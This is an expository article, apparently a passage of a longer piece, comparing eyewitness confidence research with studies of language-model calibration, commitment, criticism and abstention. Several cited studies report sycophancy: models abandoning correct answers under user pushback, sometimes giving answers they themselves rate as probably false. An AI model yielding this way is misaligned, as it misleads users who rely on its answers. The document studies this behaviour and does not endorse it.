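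*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar non-reasoning models on six sets of questions. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 comparisons. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this difference. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its counterpart (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.21 against 0.25) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

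The researchers then edited the written reasoning of another model, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and had it answer and rate its confidence again. On TriviaQA, the edits hardly changed its accuracy but had a large effect on its confidence:

| Reasoning the model could read | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 73% | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Without the part that discusses confidence | 72% | 0.06 | 0.76 |
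| Without phrases such as "maybe" | 73% | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73% | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| None | 70% | 0.15 | 0.69 |

The discussion of confidence made little difference. Alternatives and backtracking mattered most, and without them the expected calibration error was four times as high. Removing phrases such as "maybe" made the model overconfident, but its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones better. It rated almost every answer either 95% or 65%, and the answers it rated 95% were usually right.

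So the model uses its written reasoning when it rates its confidence. This doesn't require special access to its own processing, since a person reading the same text would also be less sure of an answer after seeing a good alternative. Models without reasoning training also improved when the researchers showed them three examples of this kind of reasoning. Making reasoning models continue by adding the word "Wait" didn't reliably help.

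More reasoning can also inflate confidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini answer questions with low, medium and high amounts of reasoning. More reasoning made the models more accurate and better calibrated on graduate-level science questions, but on short factual questions it added little accuracy and made calibration worse.

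The researchers also looked at questions that the models got wrong at every level of reasoning. Because every answer was wrong, ECE on these questions equals the models' average confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude from the low to the high level, so more reasoning raised confidence while accuracy stayed at zero. Confidence in right answers may have risen too, so this result doesn't show that discrimination got worse.

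These two studies are compatible because Yoon and colleagues mainly compared reasoning with little or no reasoning, while Mei and colleagues compared more reasoning with less. Reasoning helps if it turns up an alternative or a mistake, but if the model lacks the fact it needs, more reasoning may only produce more text supporting the same guess. Neither study tested this explanation directly, but it fits the difference between the science questions and the factual ones. The benefit of some reasoning also fits Michael and colleagues' finding that reasoning models adjust their confidence to difficulty much better than ordinary chat models.

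How the model uses the extra reasoning also matters. Mei and colleagues gave the finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws, then rate the original answer. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) analysed 15,282 pieces of written reasoning from 15 models and found that training models to reason makes them express uncertainty more often. These expressions of uncertainty often didn't predict whether the answer was right, whereas well-calibrated confidence did.

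Two other papers that report harm from longer reasoning are weaker evidence. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash became more overconfident with a larger reasoning budget. But the model's task was to guess how confident climate scientists were in published statements, not how likely its own answers were to be right. Letting it search the web raised its accuracy from 45% to 88%, perhaps because it could find the scientists' ratings. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions. They report harm, but the model's calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.104 with a small reasoning budget to 0.015 with the largest. The paper also reports that average confidence was more than 25 points above accuracy at every budget, which is impossible with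 an ECE that low.

Reasoning also affects another measure of confidence, the agreement between a model's answers when it is asked the same question several times. Developers often treat this agreement as a sign that the answers are right. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, without changing their parameters. Reasoning made the models much more accurate but also made their remaining mistakes more alike. On one set of mathematics problems, the chance that two of the smaller model's wrong answers to the same problem matched rose from 38% to 51%. The chance rose in all ten comparisons. Althoubi could repeat nine of them using only problems on which the model made several mistakes both with and without reasoning, and the chance rose in all nine.

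In the smaller model, a higher log-probability for the answer predicted that it was right when reasoning was off, but could predict that it was wrong when reasoning was on. A final answer often just repeats the conclusion of the working above it, so the model may give it a high probability even when the working is wrong.

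## When does an eyewitness's confidence predict accuracy?

In most of the experiments described so far, people rated their confidence within seconds of answering, but a court may ask an eyewitness to do so months or years later. When Jennifer Thompson first picked out a photo of Ronald Cotton as the man who had raped her, she hesitated for nearly five minutes and then said, "I think this is the guy." At a trial in 1985, she identified him confidently. The jury convicted Cotton, who spent more than ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him.

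Mistaken eyewitnesses played a part in more than 70% of the 349 US convictions that DNA testing had overturned by 2016. After so many confident witnesses turned out to be wrong, some US courts told juries not to treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. Wixted and Wells (2017), in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*, argue that this instruction is too broad, because a witness's confidence in court is a poor guide to accuracy but their confidence on first seeing the suspect in a fair lineup is a very good one. The two can differ because a witness's confidence can rise a lot between the first lineup and the trial.

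### Five conditions for a first lineup

In a typical US photo lineup, a witness sees six photos, one of the suspect and five of fillers, people the police know to be innocent. Wixted and Wells call a lineup pristine if it meets five conditions:

- It contains only one suspect. If everyone in it is a suspect, even a blind guess lands on someone the police might charge. Cotton's first photo lineup was like this, and the real rapist wasn't in it.
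- The suspect doesn't stand out. If the witness described a man with a moustache, the fillers need moustaches too.
- The witness hears beforehand that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is, and so can't steer the witness, even by accident.
- The officer records the witness's confidence immediately after the choice.

Wixted and Wells reanalysed experiments in which adults watched a staged crime and then saw a lineup with or without the culprit. In 15 experiments with comparable ratings, witnesses who picked the suspect with 90–100% confidence were right 97.1% of the time on average (range 94.2–99.7%), compared with 63.7% for those who picked the suspect with 0–20% confidence.

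These figures leave out witnesses who picked a filler, which is a mistake, but one that police can recognize because they know the fillers are innocent. Suppose that 85 of 100 confident witnesses correctly pick the culprit, and the other 15 pick someone from a six-person lineup that doesn't include the culprit. If the lineup is fair, only two or three of those 15 will pick the innocent suspect. Leaving out the filler picks then raises accuracy from 85% to about 97%, even though the witnesses know their own accuracy no better. The 97% figure is the right one for judging whether an identified suspect is guilty, while the 85% figure is the right one for judging how well witnesses know their own accuracy.

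An unfair lineup loses this protection. In an experiment by Wetmore and colleagues, witnesses who gave the highest confidence rating were right 100% of the time with fair lineups and 80% with biased ones. Colloff and colleagues showed people a culprit with a distinctive feature, such as a black eye. When only the suspect in the lineup had that feature, confident witnesses were right about 66% of the time, compared with 86% when the lineup was fair. (Wixted and Wells found no obvious reason why even the fair lineups did worse than usual in this experiment.)

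A possible explanation from signal detection theory is that witnesses say they are "sure" when a face matches their memory strongly enough. In a fair lineup, usually only the culprit's face will pass that threshold. If the suspect is the only person in the lineup who fits the description, the match feels stronger whether or not the suspect is guilty, so a witness who keeps the same threshold will be sure too often.

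Even careful police can create this problem. Police suspected Michael McAlister because he looked like a sketch made with the victim's help, and he spent 29 years in prison for a crime another man committed. Anyone the police find through a good sketch will resemble the culprit, so Wixted and Wells recommend choosing fillers who also resemble the sketch.

### How the share of guilty suspects changes the figure

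In most of these experiments, half of the lineups included the culprit. This share, called the base rate, may be much lower in real police work.

Suppose that 34% of witnesses confidently pick the suspect when the suspect is guilty, and 1% do so when the suspect is innocent. Another 7% pick a guilty suspect while very unsure, and 4% pick an innocent one while very unsure. These rates are invented, but at a base rate of 50% they give almost exactly the accuracy that Wixted and Wells report. In 2,000 lineups, they produce these results:

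| Guilty suspects in 2,000 lineups | Confident picks of a guilty suspect | Confident picks of an innocent suspect | Accuracy of confident picks | Accuracy of very unsure picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (50%) | 340 | 10 | 97% | 64% |
| 700 (35%) | 238 | 13 | 95% | 49% |
| 200 (10%) | 68 | 18 | 79% | 16% |

The witnesses are equally good at recognizing the culprit in every row. Their identifications become less reliable only because the police show them more innocent people.

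Wixted and Wells used data from Wetmore and colleagues' fair lineups to calculate that confident witnesses would be right about 90% of the time if 35% of lineups included the culprit. They chose 35% because a study of 348 real Houston police lineups had estimated that rate. The estimate depends on a statistical model, and the rate may be much lower in other police forces. In a national survey, more than a third of US investigators thought they needed no evidence against someone before putting them in a lineup. Requiring some evidence first would make identifications more reliable, even with the same witnesses, because more lineups would include the culprit.

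The Houston study also gives a rough idea of how accurate real witnesses are, although nobody knew for certain which suspects were guilty. Highly confident witnesses picked the suspect 72 times and a filler 17 times. There were five fillers for every suspect, so if an innocent suspect was no more likely to be picked than any one filler, about three (17/5) of the 72 suspect picks were probably wrong, which gives an accuracy of 96%. But the researchers tested only 30 of the lineups for fairness, and if innocent suspects often looked more like the culprit than the fillers did, more than three picks were wrong.

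The base rate can change again before a trial. Wixted and Wells imagine 10,000 confident identifications, of which 98% are correct. If all 200 innocent suspects go to trial but 97% of the guilty ones plead guilty, 200 innocent and 294 guilty defendants will be tried. Only about 60% of the confident identifications that juries hear about would then be correct. Under other assumptions, 96% would be. So an expert can't apply the accuracy from an experiment directly to a defendant.

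### What a word of praise can do

In a 1998 experiment by Wells and Bradfield, 352 people watched a security video and tried to identify the gunman from a set of photos. He wasn't in any of them, so everyone who picked a photo was wrong. The experimenters then told some witnesses that they had identified the suspect, told others that they had picked the wrong person, and told the rest nothing.

All the witnesses then reported how certain they had been when they made their choice. Those who had received praise remembered being more certain and having had a better view of the gunman. Most people denied that the feedback had influenced their answers, but it had influenced them as much as it influenced those who admitted it.

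In 2014, Steblay, Wells and Douglass combined studies of this effect with about 7,000 participants in total. Confirming feedback raised mistaken witnesses' certainty by about one standard deviation, so the average witness who received it was more certain than roughly 84% of those who received none. The feedback also raised witnesses' ratings of how good their view had been and how much attention they had paid.

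The feedback raised witnesses' confidence but can't have made their identifications more accurate, because it came afterward. Feedback also makes it harder to tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones by their confidence, because it raises confidence more in the mistaken ones.

Hearing that the police agree can reasonably make a witness more confident, since the police may have other evidence. But the experimenters asked how certain people had been *before* the feedback, and later information should not change that answer. In a 2000 newspaper article, Thompson recalled having been completely confident when she first picked out Cotton.

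Even subtle feedback can raise a witness's confidence. Garrioch and Brimacombe had volunteers run lineups from a fixed script and led some of them to believe that the culprit was in a particular position, though he wasn't in the lineup. Witnesses who chose the person in that position were much more confident than those whose lineup was run by someone with no such belief. Every volunteer running a lineup denied giving any feedback, and 95% of the witnesses thought they had received none. This is why the officer running a lineup shouldn't know who the suspect is.

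A lineup can also affect a witness's confidence in later identifications by making a face familiar. The Association for Psychological Science's *One and Done* describes the case of Charles Don Flores, a Hispanic man with a crew cut. A witness had described a white man with shoulder-length hair and rejected a photo lineup that included Flores. By the trial, she had no doubt that he was the man she had seen. Wixted thinks she had come to recognize his face from the lineup. If so, she made much the same mistake as people who read a name on a list and the next day mistake it for a famous person's.

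### What the exoneration records can show

The law professor Brandon Garrett obtained trial records for 161 people who were convicted partly on mistaken eyewitness testimony and later cleared by DNA evidence. In 34 of these cases, witnesses testified that they had been unsure at first. In 64, they had first picked a filler, another suspect or nobody, and in 15 they said they had never seen the culprit's face. Some cases had more than one of these problems, and 91 (57%) had at least one.

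Wixted has argued from these cases that mistaken witnesses were typically not confident at the first test. Garrett disagrees. In *Convicting with confidence?*, Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020) point out that the information about that test comes from what witnesses remembered at trial. The police had recorded the whole identification procedure in only four of the 161 cases.

Since feedback tends to make people remember being more confident than they were, a witness who admitted in court to early doubts probably had them. In the other 70 cases, nobody knows whether the witness had been confident, because lawyers didn't always ask. A witness who picks a filler may be sure of that choice, so the 64 cases aren't clear evidence of low confidence. Picking a filler should still make a court doubt the witness's later identification of the defendant.

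Science Focus' *Decades of research say eyewitness testimony can't be trusted* describes a larger analysis that Wixted published in 2025. The analysis covered more than 900 exonerations involving mistaken eyewitnesses and found reports of the first identification for 208 of them. In 18 of these, the witness confidently picked the innocent suspect from the start. In the other 190, the witness rejected the lineup, picked a filler or identified the suspect only hesitantly.

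About 9% of these mistaken witnesses had been confident at first. We can't work out from this how often confident witnesses are wrong, because a list of wrongful convictions leaves out all the confident witnesses who were right. The exoneration records would look the same if 582 confident witnesses had been right for every 18 who were wrong, an accuracy of 97%, or if only 18 had been right, an accuracy of 50%.

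The 208 cases may not be typical even of mistaken identifications. Fewer than a quarter of the exonerations had a report of the first identification. Wixted also told Science Focus of five exonerations in which a weak or negative first identification helped overturn the conviction. If doubts at the first lineup make a wrongful conviction easier to overturn, mistakes by witnesses who were confident from the start are less likely to be discovered.

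The records do support the more limited conclusion that in many wrongful convictions, the witness's low confidence at the first lineup could have warned the court. Other witnesses were confident and mistaken even at that stage. Wixted and Wells think low initial confidence should count against an identification however well the police ran the lineup, and Berkowitz and colleagues agree that it may be a real warning sign. The two sides disagree mainly about high confidence.

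### Can a good lineup be too late?

The critics' main concern is that a witness's memory may have changed before the first lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues imagine a shop clerk who is punched by a customer and later sees a newspaper photo of a man arrested for a similar attack. The clerk decides this is the same man, goes to the police and confidently picks him from a lineup. Even if the police run the lineup perfectly, the clerk's confidence could come from the newspaper photo.

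Real witnesses also form beliefs about suspects before any lineup. Berkowitz and colleagues counted 703 cases involving mistaken eyewitnesses in the National Registry of Exonerations. In 321 of them, the innocent person first became a suspect because of an eyewitness's memory. Sometimes the person matched a description the witness had given, or the witness saw them in the street and called the police. When a witness has already identified someone in the street, the formal lineup isn't the first test of the witness's memory.

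Confidence may also be a weaker sign of accuracy in some people than in others. Berkowitz and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who were bad at recognizing faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. A court usually won't know how good a witness is at recognizing faces.

Poor viewing conditions may make confident identifications rarer without making them less accurate. Wixted and Wells suggest that witnesses with a weak memory usually notice that no face matches it well, and lower their confidence. In one of the experiments they reanalysed, confident witnesses were equally accurate whether they had seen the culprit for 5 seconds or 90.

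Moore, Zwemer and colleagues (2025) tested this under more difficult conditions in *Using live-action 360-degree video to assess the impact of exposure duration*. They showed 842 children aged 5 to 13 and 213 adults a video of a theft in a virtual reality headset. Two men stole a woman's bags after being in view for 6 or 34 seconds. Each participant then saw two fair lineups, one with a thief and one without, and rated their confidence on a four-point emoji scale.

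Every group remembered the thieves very poorly. Even the best group, adults who had the longer view, picked the thief from only 24% of the lineups that included him. Their d′ was 0.66, compared with 0.14 for the youngest children with the shorter view. When children gave the highest confidence rating, the suspect they picked was guilty only about 56% of the time, hardly better than chance. For children aged 9 to 13, the figure was about 70%.

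Moore and colleagues conclude that the claim about pristine conditions failed for both children and adults. The result for children matters for courts, but Wixted and Wells had limited their claim to adults and named children as a likely exception. The adults made too few highly confident identifications for Moore and colleagues to calculate how accurate those identifications were. Wixted and Wells would predict few such identifications if people with a weak memory lower their confidence, so this experiment doesn't refute their claim about adults.

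Other experiments provide better evidence against the claim. Moore and colleagues list several in which confident adults were less than 95% accurate, for example when they had seen the culprit from far away or when several viewing conditions were bad at once. They chose 95% as the cut-off because Wixted and Wells had called confident witnesses "remarkably accurate". By this standard, 90% accuracy would count against the claim, although the witnesses' confidence would still be informative. High confidence at a fair first lineup is therefore useful evidence, but it doesn't guarantee the same accuracy for every kind of witness and viewing condition.

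### Getting the first report on record

The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Eyewitness Identification* (2025), a chapter in a manual for US judges, says that a witness's initial confidence may be related to accuracy under well-defined conditions. That relation can weaken as the police, lawyers or the media influence the witness, and it is weakest in the courtroom. The guide also discourages experts from giving a numerical probability that a particular witness is right, because too many facts about each case are unknown.

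Its main example is Uriah Courtney, who received a life sentence for a sexual assault and spent eight years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. The victim told the jury she was sure, but when she first saw Courtney's photo, she had said that he looked "most similar" and that she was 60% confident. The lineup was also flawed. The witnesses had described a man with a goatee, but only two of the five fillers had any facial hair, and the officer knew who the suspect was.

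In a recent survey described by Science Focus, 90% of memory experts agreed that a witness's confidence can be informative if the police follow best practices and ask about it immediately after the identification. The National Academies recommend that the police write down the witness's confidence, film the procedure, and have it run by officers who don't know which person is the suspect.

These rules matter because the confidence witnesses report after hearing the officer's opinion partly reflects that opinion. A jury that hears from both may count the same evidence twice, because it doesn't know that the officer influenced the witness. If the police don't write down the first rating, they can't recover it by asking the witness later, because feedback changes people's memory of how confident they were. Similarly, if someone criticizes a language model's answer before asking for its confidence,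 the model's rating may partly reflect the criticism.

Learning that a confident witness was unsure at first doesn't always make jurors trust the witness less. It did for mock jurors in one experiment that Wixted and Wells describe. In another, the witness explained that they had been nervous at the time but were confident now, and mock jurors gave more weight to the later confidence. Wixted and Wells suggest that courts could allow witnesses to report only their initial confidence. Police would then have to record it, which many US forces still don't do routinely.

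## How do commitment and criticism change a model's confidence?

A witness can't forget having picked someone out of a lineup, so researchers can't ask them to judge the photos again as if for the first time. Researchers can do this with a language model, because its parameters don't change during a conversation and its only record of an earlier answer is the text in its prompt. They can ask the same question again and either leave the first answer in the prompt or remove it.

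Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, did this with several models, mainly the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Each question gave a city and two possible latitudes, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. Gemma chose one, and the researchers took its confidence from the token probabilities of the two options, rescaled to bring them closer to its accuracy of about 76%. They then gave it a second prompt, which varied in three ways:

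- It showed Gemma's first answer or replaced it with "xx".
- It reported that another language model had agreed or disagreed, or it hid that model's answer too.
- It gave the other model's accuracy as 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%, where 50% is no better than guessing.

The researchers made up the other model, so they could set its advice and accuracy. Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations.

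Gemma changed its answer on 13.1% of trials when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. With its first answer visible, it changed only after opposing advice. The 32.5% includes some noise, because the researchers sampled Gemma's answers from its probabilities and it sometimes chose the other option the second time by chance. The averages imply that this happened on about 12% of trials with a hidden answer and no advice.

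The confidence scores are better evidence, because this kind of noise doesn't raise or lower them on average. Showing Gemma its own answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points. Without advice, its confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy when the answer was hidden, but was 21 points too high when the answer was visible.

Racetrack bettors were likewise more confident just after placing a bet. Some doubters may have dropped out before betting, but that could not happen with Gemma, because it committed to an answer every time and the researchers decided when it could see that answer.

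Three further experiments tested simpler explanations. Gemma might have copied its old answer without rereading the question, so the researchers asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its first answer with the wrong one. It changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time, but its own correct answers only 8.8% of the time. Gemma might also give more weight to text in the prompt than to knowledge stored in its parameters. But the gap remained when the cities were fictional and the prompt listed all their latitudes. Gemma then changed 17.2% of its answers when it could see its first answer and 33.2% when that answer was hidden.

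In the third experiment, the prompt attributed the first answer to another model of similar size. The gap then vanished, with changes on 33.2% of trials when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. The source of the answer therefore matters. But the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, so Gemma may have ignored the answer for lack of evidence that it was reliable. When the answer is its own, Gemma may be treating it as extra evidence. That would be a mistake, because both its first and second answers draw on the same knowledge.

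### How far should confidence fall after criticism?

Suppose a model is 70% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses a. Option b would be right in 700 of 1,000 such cases, and the adviser would wrongly choose a in 210 of them. Option a would be right in the other 300, and the adviser would correctly choose it in 210. So when the adviser chooses a, each option is equally likely to be right, and the model's confidence in b should fall to 50%. If the adviser chooses b, it should rise to 84%.

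When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice moved its confidence, on average, 2.58 times as far as it should have by this calculation. Agreeing advice moved it 1.1 times as far. In the example, these ratios would mean that confidence falls from 70% to about 18% after disagreement, instead of to 50%, and rises to 86% after agreement, instead of to 84%.

The overreaction also shows in how confident Gemma had to be to keep its answer. A rational observer should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the observer's own confidence.

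| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which switching makes sense | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser who is right 50% of the time is only guessing, so Gemma should have ignored the advice in the first row. Instead, it usually switched unless it was at least 77% confident.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute the results to two separate tendencies. Seeing its own answer makes the model too confident in it, and contradiction lowers its confidence too much. These effects partly cancel when the model sees both its answer and an objection. After opposing advice, Gemma's confidence in its first answer was 30 points too low when the answer was hidden, but 9 points too high when it was visible. The same model can therefore seem stubborn or easily swayed, depending on the exchange.

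They argue that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily with its user, can't explain this by itself, because it should make agreement as persuasive as disagreement. The results also differ from the confirmation bias that Rollwage and colleagues found in confident people, who took in evidence more readily when it supported their choice. But when Gemma was shown its answer and the adviser agreed, its confidence was mostly above 90% already, which left little room to detect such a bias.

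Both tendencies also appeared in the larger Gemma 3 27B and in GPT-4o, where opposing advice moved confidence 3.4 and 2.4 times too far. Showing GPT-4o its own answer only slightly reduced how often it changed that answer after opposing advice, from 88% to 84%. The reasoning model o1-preview changed 18.1% of visible answers and 42.6% of hidden ones, but OpenAI didn't provide the token probabilities needed to measure its confidence.

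### Newer models and their own answers

The first tendency still appears in later models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how confident they were that it was correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own earlier message or in the user's. Six open models were more confident when it appeared in their own message, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on the confidence measure. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

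The researchers tested every option this way, including ones the model wouldn't have chosen, so an answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise the model's confidence in it. Only one of the four options can be right, so confidence across them should add up to 100%. When each option was presented as the model's own answer, the open models' average ratings added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the measure. When the options came from the user, the total was lower but still too high, at 135% to 243%.

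Seeing their earlier answers also makes newer models less likely to change them. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested 11 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, most of them with little or no reasoning. The models judged whether the narrators of 240 short stories had acted wrongly. When a model could see its earlier verdict, it usually changed that verdict less often than when it answered afresh. This matches the 2025 pattern for answers, though the study didn't measure confidence.

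### Newer models under criticism

Models now differ in how they respond to disagreement. As *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) recounts, an earlier study found that models reversed about 46% of their answers after a simple "are you sure?". Huang and Zhang compared the models' replies with and without one line of pushback, keeping the rest of the conversation the same. Claude Opus 5 hardly changed its verdicts on the moral stories. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly questioned the verdict without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13 and 22 points, respectively. A model's reaction to one kind of criticism barely predicted its reaction to the other.

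Models yield more when they are unsure. In Huang and Zhang's study, the effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on stories where a model's own verdicts had varied than on those where they had always been the same. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) also found that low initial confidence predicted yielding to persuasion. Models' stated confidence fell over the rounds before they changed their minds.

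A changed answer can be an improvement. On a set of arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers much more often than right ones when the user disagreed, typically after redoing the calculation. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite answer, usually without showing any new work. Two small models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) abandoned 42–43% of their right answers under pressure, but corrected only 12.5–14% of their wrong ones. (Part of this difference is unsurprising, since there are many ways to leave a right answer and only one way to reach it.)

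### Praise and repeated questions

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, measured answers and confidence in the same conversations. Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, getting 119 right, and then received one of several replies:

| Second message | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected | Change in stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 5 | 0 | −10 points |
| Says the answer is correct and asks again | 8 | 2 | −10 points |
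| Says the answer is wrong | 71 | 12 | −16 points |
| States a wrong answer | 77 | 1 | −14 points |
| Says the answer is wrong and states the right one | 15 | 65 | −15 points |

(Most of the 15 losses in the last row were probably marking errors, because the first answer had already matched a looser version of the right one.)

Praise and asking again each lowered stated confidence by 10 points, so the extra turn of conversation probably caused the drop. But Phi-4's stated confidence rose after all four of the main kinds of message, including a challenge with a wrong answer. The study tested only simple agreement, so warmer or repeated praise might have a different effect.

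Token probability changed in the opposite direction. When Qwen repeated an answer after praise or a second request, the average probability it gave to the answer's tokens rose by 14 points. Repetition alone makes text more probable, so the rise doesn't show that the model had become more confident that its answer was correct.

A third measure, the probability Qwen gave to "true" when asked whether its current answer was true, barely changed after praise or a second request. But when a challenge with a wrong suggestion led Qwen to abandon a right answer, this probability fell by 85 points, to an average of at most 15%. The user had got Qwen to give answers that it rated as probably false. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) found something similar in some of the 15 models it tested. They corrected a user who calmly misreported the model's earlier choice, but gave up the same choice under mild social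 pressure.

The 2025 pattern holds only in part for newer models. They still rate an answer more highly when it appears to be their own, but their reaction to criticism varies widely. None of these newer studies compared a frontier model's loss of confidence after criticism with a Bayesian calculation, so it isn't clear whether models that now keep their answers when criticized also lose only as much confidence as they should.

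The effect of a visible answer on a model's confidence has a plausible counterpart in people, who similarly become surer after committing to a bet. The experiments directly tested what causes the model's behaviour by showing, hiding or reattributing the answer. But they didn't identify the internal process that produces it, or show that this process resembles the one in people.

### Why would a model defer or stay consistent?

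People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, so training on human ratings could teach a model to back down when someone objects. Training text may also teach it to stick to its answers, since people who have just given an answer often defend it. Kumaran and colleagues suggest repeating their experiment on models that weren't trained on human ratings.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, provide evidence that seeking approval doesn't fully explain why models accept users' wrong claims. They tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions the models could answer, adding a claim that a wrong option was right. The models also followed such claims when they came from sources other than the user, and did so more often when the prompt said the source had been more accurate in the past. Telling the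 models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference.

The same process may also help models accept good corrections. When half of the claims were right and half were wrong, Sonnet 5 adopted 78% of those from users and 98% of those from sources described as trustworthy. Opus 5 adopted only 21% and 27%, so it was harder both to mislead and to correct. When Shapira and colleagues removed a tiny set of weights that supported deference to users in open models, the models also responded less to reliable corrections. Still, models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user may have some special influence.

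These causes probably differ from those in eyewitnesses, but late confidence reports have the same problem. A witness's report mixes memory with what other people have said, and a model's rating mixes its knowledge with its earlier answer and the user's reaction. Unlike the police, who can't undo what a witness has heard, a user can delete the conversation and ask the model again.

### When to ask for a rating

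To learn how likely a model's first answer is to be right, it is best to ask the model before giving feedback, in a fresh context that contains only the question and the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend putting the answer in the user's message, because this improved calibration in the models they tested. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models separated working code from faulty code better in a new context (AUROC 0.99) than in the conversation where they had written it (0.92).

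A fresh context won't improve every rating. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence averaged 28% on its first answers, although 59% were right, so lowering its ratings further would have made them worse. After a challenge with a wrong suggestion, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, with AUROC rising from 0.56 to 0.73, while the AUROC for token probability fell from 0.85 to 0.63. But the later scores are for the answers Qwen gave after the challenge, so they don't show that criticism improves ratings of its first answers.

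Asking for confidence can also affect the answer. In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, asking models to rate their confidence as they answered made them easier to persuade in 12 of 18 combinations of model and question set. Saving the answer first and asking for the rating in a separate conversation is therefore safer.

Starting a new conversation removes the influence of the old one, but it doesn't give the model knowledge it lacks. When Tran used a new chat to repeat the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B had already got wrong twice, the model got all of them wrong again.

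## Do language models answer when they know, or when answering pays?

A language model that lacks the knowledge to answer a question can avoid a mistake by abstaining. For a model, then, readiness to act means readiness to answer rather than abstain. A model may abstain because its confidence is low or because its training or instructions favor abstaining. To tell these apart, researchers need to measure confidence before the model has the option to abstain.

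*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports an experiment in four phases. The researchers took hard factual questions from the SimpleQA dataset, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and paired each with one right answer and three wrong ones. In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers. The researchers measured confidence by the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy. In a separate prompt, they showed each model its answer and asked for a verbal confidence rating on a ten-level scale. In the second phase, the models saw the same 1,000 questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

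### The same questions with a way out

In the first phase, when GPT-4o had to answer, it got 63.7% of the questions right. With the option to abstain, it abstained on 56.6%, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. It abstained more often on questions where its confidence had been low in the first phase. Confidence had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search of Wikipedia turned up relevant text.

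The researchers then estimated each model's implied threshold, the confidence at which it was as likely to abstain as to answer. For GPT-4o, this was about 77%. The change from abstaining to answering was gradual, with each extra 10 points of confidence lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. The estimated threshold depends on the statistical model, and the published coefficients imply one of about 56% when confidence is the only predictor.

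| Model | Accuracy when it had to answer | Share of questions it abstained on | Accuracy on the questions it answered | Implied threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% |

All four models had the same instructions, but Gemma's threshold was about half of GPT-4o's. A fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, skipped only 4% of questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. Confidence helps predict which questions a model will skip, but models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how many they skip.

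These thresholds may not apply outside the experiment, because the prompt encouraged caution. It told the models that some questions might have no correct answer, which wasn't true, and that it was better to be safe than sorry.

By abstaining, GPT-4o also gave up about 337 right answers out of 1,000 questions and avoided about 229 wrong ones. This is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

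### Turning abstention up and down

In the third phase, the researchers steered Gemma's activations on 500 questions. Without steering, it abstained on about 28% of them. Strong steering in one direction raised this to 66.5%, and in the other direction lowered it to 7.0%.

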